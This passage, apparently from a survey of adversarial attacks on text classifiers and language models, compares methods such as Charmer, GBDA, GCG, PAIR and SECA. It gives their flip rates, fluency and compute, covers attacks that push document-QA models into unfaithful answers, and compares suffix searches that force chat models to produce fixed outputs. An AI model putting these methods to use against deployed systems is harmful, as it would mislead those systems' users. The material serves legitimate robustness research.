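| Pruthi's typo attack | 90.9% (610) | 17.7% (120) | 57.6% (741) | 62.2% (487) | 90.0% (278) |
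| Charmer | 100% (569) † | 97.7% (154) † | 100% (999) † | 97.0% (987) † | 98.5% (161) † |
| Charmer-Fast | 100% (645) | 94.7% (191) | 100% (1,158) | 89.6% (972) † | 95.9% (220) |

Charmer has the highest flip rate on every task, so it is always on the Pareto front. The other methods on the front vary by task. GBDA is on it for film reviews and MNLI, but BERT-Attack dominates GBDA on QNLI, and Charmer does on news.

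Measured by perplexity, Charmer's texts are much less fluent on short inputs than on long ones. Charmer mostly inserts punctuation marks, such as brackets and dollar signs, and one strange token greatly raises the perplexity of a short sentence. Low perplexity on QNLI and AG News therefore doesn't prove that these tasks allow more natural attacks, especially as the table doesn't give the perplexity of the original texts.

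Adding similarity as a third measure puts more methods on the Pareto front. On SST-2, BERT-Attack and TextBugger join it with similarities of 0.87 and 0.91, compared with 0.85 for GBDA and 0.90 for Charmer.

An attack that succeeds only on easy texts can also look better than it is. On RTE, Charmer-Fast averaged 1.36 edits per text, compared with 1.55 for Charmer. The researchers explain that Charmer-Fast failed on the hard examples, which need more edits, so its average left them out. The same effect could inflate BAE's similarity score on news, which was the highest (0.97) even though BAE flipped only 17.1% of answers. A fairer comparison would use only texts that both attacks flipped.

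### Why GBDA flips so few news topics

Abad Rocamora and colleagues report a far lower flip rate for GBDA on AG News than Guo and colleagues' original results imply. Abad Rocamora and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their similarity scores suggest a likely cause. The table compares the two studies' results on BERT. For MNLI, both studies changed only the hypothesis, which is the second sentence in each pair.

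| Study | AG News: flip rate | AG News: similarity | MNLI: flip rate | MNLI: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GBDA study | 96% | 0.80 | 93% | 0.82 |
| Charmer study | 42% | 0.93 | 98% | 0.73 |

The Charmer study reports similarity in a separate table, where GBDA's flip rates differ slightly from those above. They are 42.1% on AG News and 98.0% on MNLI. Both studies measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder. On AG News, GBDA stayed closer to the original stories and flipped fewer answers in the Charmer study than in the other study. On MNLI, it moved further from the original hypotheses and flipped more. The two studies probably sampled different points on GBDA's trade-off between similarity and flip rate.

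Different settings may explain part of the gap between the two studies' results. Guo and colleagues chose the margin and the similarity weight on held-out data, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran every rival attack with its default settings. The studies also used different BERT classifiers and different samples of news stories, which may also contribute to the gap. Running GBDA on one classifier with several similarity weights would show how much the weight affects the results.

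The benchmark measures GBDA's performance without tuning, so it does not show that GBDA is inherently weak on news.

### Length, number of classes and sentence pairs

Six of the ten attacks tested on all five tasks had their lowest flip rate on AG News. This could have several causes, but the study did not vary any of them separately.

The number of classes probably doesn't explain why flip rates differ between tasks. AG News has four topics, MNLI has three labels and the other tasks have two. More labels give an attack more wrong answers to aim for, so if the number of classes has any effect, it should make AG News easier to attack. QNLI and RTE both have two labels, yet GBDA flipped 48.1% of answers on one and 76.6% on the other.

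Those two tasks also both use sentence pairs, and the attacks changed only the second sentence. The unchanged first sentence may preserve some evidence for the correct label, but the same is true of MNLI, where flip rates were high.

Text length fits the results better. Film-review sentences have about 106 characters on average, while news stories have up to 844. QNLI's second sentence, taken from a passage that may answer the question, tends to be longer than RTE's claims. In a long text, several words may support the correct label, so changing one has less effect. Guo and colleagues likewise found MNLI's longer first sentences harder to attack than its second sentences, although the two also play different roles in the task.

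A long text also has more places to attack. Charmer flipped the predicted topic of 98.5% of news texts with an average of 3.7 character edits, often near the beginning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that the classifier relies on the headline. If so, length mainly hinders attacks that cannot find the few words that determine the prediction.

TextGrad, Pruthi's typo attack and CWBA did better on news than on at least one shorter task, so length does not affect all attacks equally. The flip rate also depends on the model attacked. On RTE, BERT-Attack flipped 68.0% of BERT's answers, 31.3% of RoBERTa's and 90.8% of Llama 2's. Changing the model can therefore affect the flip rate as much as changing the task.

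Researchers could test the effect of length directly by cutting the same news stories to several lengths and attacking the same classifier each time. To test the effect of the number of classes, they could merge some of the topics and retrain the classifier.

### Texts that are hard to translate

Some searches do not need to preserve the original meaning. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup et al., 2026) changes English sentences to build harder tests for translation systems. The meaning can change because the system is tested on translating the new sentence, not the original. The new sentence still has to make sense, because a poor translation of nonsense reveals little about the system.

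Their method, Adversarial Translation Optimization (ATO), uses gradients to shortlist token replacements and beam search to keep 50 versions of a text. Its loss combines three terms:

total = D + 20 · G + 50 · (1 − cos)

D is the translation quality that a model called Sentinel predicts from the English text alone, so a lower value means a harder text. G is a grammar classifier's cross-entropy loss for the label "acceptable". The cosine compares a candidate with the average of the current beam, not with the original text, so it does not preserve the original's meaning.

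ATO has two versions. ATO-Direct can replace whole words only with other whole words, and it returns the candidate with the lowest perplexity. ATO-TwoPhase can use word fragments in its first phase, which often produces nonsense. Its second phase ignores difficulty and searches only for lower perplexity under the language model Qwen 2.5 72B. In one example, a sentence about a report by the Iraq Study Group becomes "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

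Three systems translated 200 texts into five languages. The table shows the results, where xCOMET is an automatic score of translation quality from 0 to 1. People also rated versions of 25 texts, and one system's translations of them, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Text | Perplexity | xCOMET | Grammar, human rating | Plausibility, human rating | Translation quality, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
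| Original | 69 | 0.93 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Paraphrase | 62 | 0.88 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Two words replaced by Qwen | 119 | 0.86 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| ATO-Direct | 225 | 0.86 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 69 | 0.82 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

ATO-TwoPhase made the hardest texts, as measured by xCOMET, and restored perplexity to its original level, but people gave these texts the lowest ratings for grammar and plausibility. The search had optimized perplexity without making the texts equally natural to readers. The second phase, which restored perplexity, took about 191 of the roughly 204 processor-hours needed to create two datasets of 350 texts each.

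ATO-Direct offers no clear advantage over asking Qwen to replace two words. Both lowered xCOMET to 0.86, but Qwen's texts had lower perplexity and higher ratings for grammar and plausibility. ATO-Direct was slightly more effective on a second automatic measure, and human raters scored the translations of its texts lower than those of Qwen's.

The human ratings are weaker evidence than the xCOMET scores that the ATO-TwoPhase texts are harder to translate. The 95% confidence intervals for human-rated translation quality overlap between the originals (3.5 to 4.1) and ATO-TwoPhase (3.1 to 3.7). xCOMET scores fell consistently, by 0.13 for the weakest of the three systems and 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash. By language, the drop ranged from 0.07 for German to between 0.12 and 0.14 for Czech, Russian and Icelandic.

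Kalikman and colleagues also looked at individual translation mistakes. When ATO-Direct introduced the phrase "sorry investment", one system translated it into Spanish as an investment that had initially seemed a failure. In another text, the system left out an unexpected word. Such errors are informative because the English, though odd, can be translated.

### Token search and rewording on the same questions

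Language-model rewriting has a clear advantage when the new text must mean exactly the same as the original. Sharma and colleagues compared both approaches on questions about a document. An attack succeeded if it changed a faithful answer into one unfaithful to the document and a judge model rated the new question equivalent to the original.

Adapted versions of GCG and of a synonym search called AutoDAN replaced words inside the question. BERT suggested the replacements, and a cosine similarity filter removed those that changed the question too much. PAIR and SECA instead had a language model reword the whole question. The table gives the average flip rate across five open models, with the median perplexity in brackets.

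| Dataset | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | SECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FailSafeQA (long financial documents) | 10% (720) | 1% (233) | 15% (85) | 32% (99) |
| ANAH-v2 (general knowledge) | 3% (1,145) | 0.4% (822) | 16% (89) | 23% (140) |
| FaithEval (documents that contradict common knowledge) | 19% (143) | 6% (55) | 31% (31) | 49% (47) |

On these averages, PAIR and SECA beat both token searches on flip rate and perplexity on every dataset. Of the two rewriters, SECA flips more answers, but PAIR's questions have lower perplexity. The table has no similarity column because an attack counted as successful only if the new question was equivalent to the original.

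The comparison also favours the rewriters because PAIR and SECA consulted a model about equivalence during the search, while GCG and AutoDAN used a cosine filter, which takes less compute. A token search could therefore pursue questions that passed the filter but failed the final check. Consulting a judge about each of the thousands of candidates in a token search would have taken too much compute, so the rewriters' advantage partly reflects how few candidates they need.

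The judge is reasonably reliable. On 150 examples, its Cohen's kappas with two human annotators were 0.68 and 0.64 for equivalence. Agreement about unfaithful answers was higher, at 0.80 and 0.86.

In many of the failures, the model declined, hedged or said it lacked information instead of making a false statement. This happened in 56% of SECA's successful attacks. GCG, AutoDAN and SECA all searched for questions that made the model say it could not answer.

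Sharma and colleagues also tested SRA, which appends up to three tokens to the unchanged question. It had the highest average flip rate on all three datasets, from 30% to 65%, and usually low perplexity. They do not consider SRA strictly comparable with the other methods because it adds a trigger instead of rewording the question. Its success still shows that a token search can produce fluent inputs when it changes very little.

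### Search strength at equal compute

GCG's weak results on those questions reflect both the limits on its replacements and how well it searches. To compare only the searches, Ben-Tov and Sharif removed the requirements for fluency and similarity. Each of 14 methods searched for added text that would make one of four open chat models produce a fixed output. They gave every method the same compute limit and ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached.

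The best-ranked methods used gradient-guided token swaps. PAL, a variant of GCG with slightly different candidate sampling, had an average rank of about 3. MAC, which also uses earlier gradients, averaged about 3.5 and GCG about 4.5. GBDA and PEZ were well behind. HotFlip, which never tests the true loss, came last, which fits the earlier evidence that gradient estimates alone are unreliable.

RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, averaged about 5, with no statistically significant difference from GCG. It still needs score access. RAL's success is less surprising given that skipping the gradient saves almost no compute: a backward pass takes about as much as two forward passes, while GCG uses 512 forward passes per step to test candidates. But RAL tests only 32 candidates at a time, so it can take about 16 times as many steps with the same compute. Frequent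 small improvements may make up for a poorer shortlist of candidates.

The methods ranked similarly on a second task, which used embedding models (rank correlation 0.94). With a tenth of the original budget, the ranking was still close to the full-budget one (correlation 0.91), but with a thirtieth the correlation fell to 0.58. Some methods based on beam search do well early and then stop improving.

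*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) also compares methods at equal compute. Each method had to find 15 tokens that made a model produce 10 random tokens. The table shows the average loss across five models.

| Method | Type | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM, the best existing method | Gradient-guided swaps | 3.23 |
| GCG with tuned settings | Gradient-guided swaps | 3.26 |
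| MAC | Gradient-guided swaps | 3.85 |
| GCG | Gradient-guided swaps | 4.43 |
| PGD for text | Continuous | 4.44 |
| AutoPrompt | Gradient-guided swaps | 9.24 |
| LLS, the best gradient-free method | Gradient-free | 10.51 |
| GBDA | Continuous | 11.01 |
| PEZ | Continuous | 11.21 |

GBDA and PEZ again trail GCG by a wide margin. PGD for text also optimises continuous values but matches GCG, so continuous search alone does not explain the gap. The gradient-free methods that *Claudini* tested do much worse than RAL did in Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking, but *Claudini* did not test RAL. RAL is therefore the only evidence that a search can match GCG without gradients.

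A method's settings matter as much as the choice among the better methods. Tuning GCG lowered its loss from 4.43 to 3.26, almost as low as the best existing method's. An AI agent then wrote new search algorithms, mostly by combining parts of existing ones, and the best of them had an average loss of 1.85.

A low loss doesn't show that a text is fluent or close to the original in meaning. Neither comparison required readable text or started from a text whose meaning the search had to keep, and *Claudini* removed fluency terms from the methods that had them. Methods can rank very differently when fluency or similarity matters. GBDA is near the bottom of both rankings, yet it had the lowest perplexity of all the attacks on film-review sentences in the Charmer study. GCG reaches a lower loss than most methods but did far worse than SECA when questions had to keep their meaning.

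### Method families compared

The table shows typical results for each family. The rows cover different tasks, victim models and limits, so their order is not a ranking. Costs are per text unless otherwise noted. The studies computed perplexity with different scoring models and on texts of different lengths, and some report only the increase over the original text. A dash means the study reports no suitable figure.

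| Family and example | Access | Cost | Flip rate | Fluency | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided swaps: HotFlip, characters in news | White-box | About 200 forward and 200 backward passes | Over 90% | – | About 4% of characters changed |
| Gradient-guided swaps: GCG, document questions | White-box | Usually 513 forward passes per step | 3–19% | Median perplexity 143–1,145 | Judge must find the question equivalent |
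| Projection: PEZ, classification prompts | White-box | One forward and one backward pass per step | – | Incoherent English | No original text |
| Decoding from embedding space: T-PGD, film-review sentences | White-box surrogate, victim's labels | About 211 queries in one test | 94–97% | Perplexity rises by 291–344 | 0.89–0.92 |
| Token distribution: GBDA, five tasks | White-box | 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes in the original study | 47–98% | Perplexity 124–747 | 0.73–0.93 |
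| Character search: Charmer, five tasks | Scores | Roughly 2,000 queries on short reviews | 97–100% | Perplexity 154–999 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Sentence search: S2B2, news and reviews | Scores | Up to 1,000 queries | 62–81% | Perplexity 99–110 on reviews | 0.65–0.72 |
| Label-only, random start: LBA, film-review sentences | Labels | 50 queries | 91% | Perplexity 209 | 0.85 |
| Label-only, from the original: LimeAttack, film-review sentences | Labels | 100 queries | 28% | – | 0.96 |
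| Trained rewriter: Roth and colleagues, film-review sentences | Scores | 48 queries, after 4–64 hours of training | 86% | Must pass an acceptability filter | At least 0.8 |
| Prompted rewriter: SECA, document questions | Scores | – | 23–49% | Median perplexity 47–140 | Judge must find the question equivalent |
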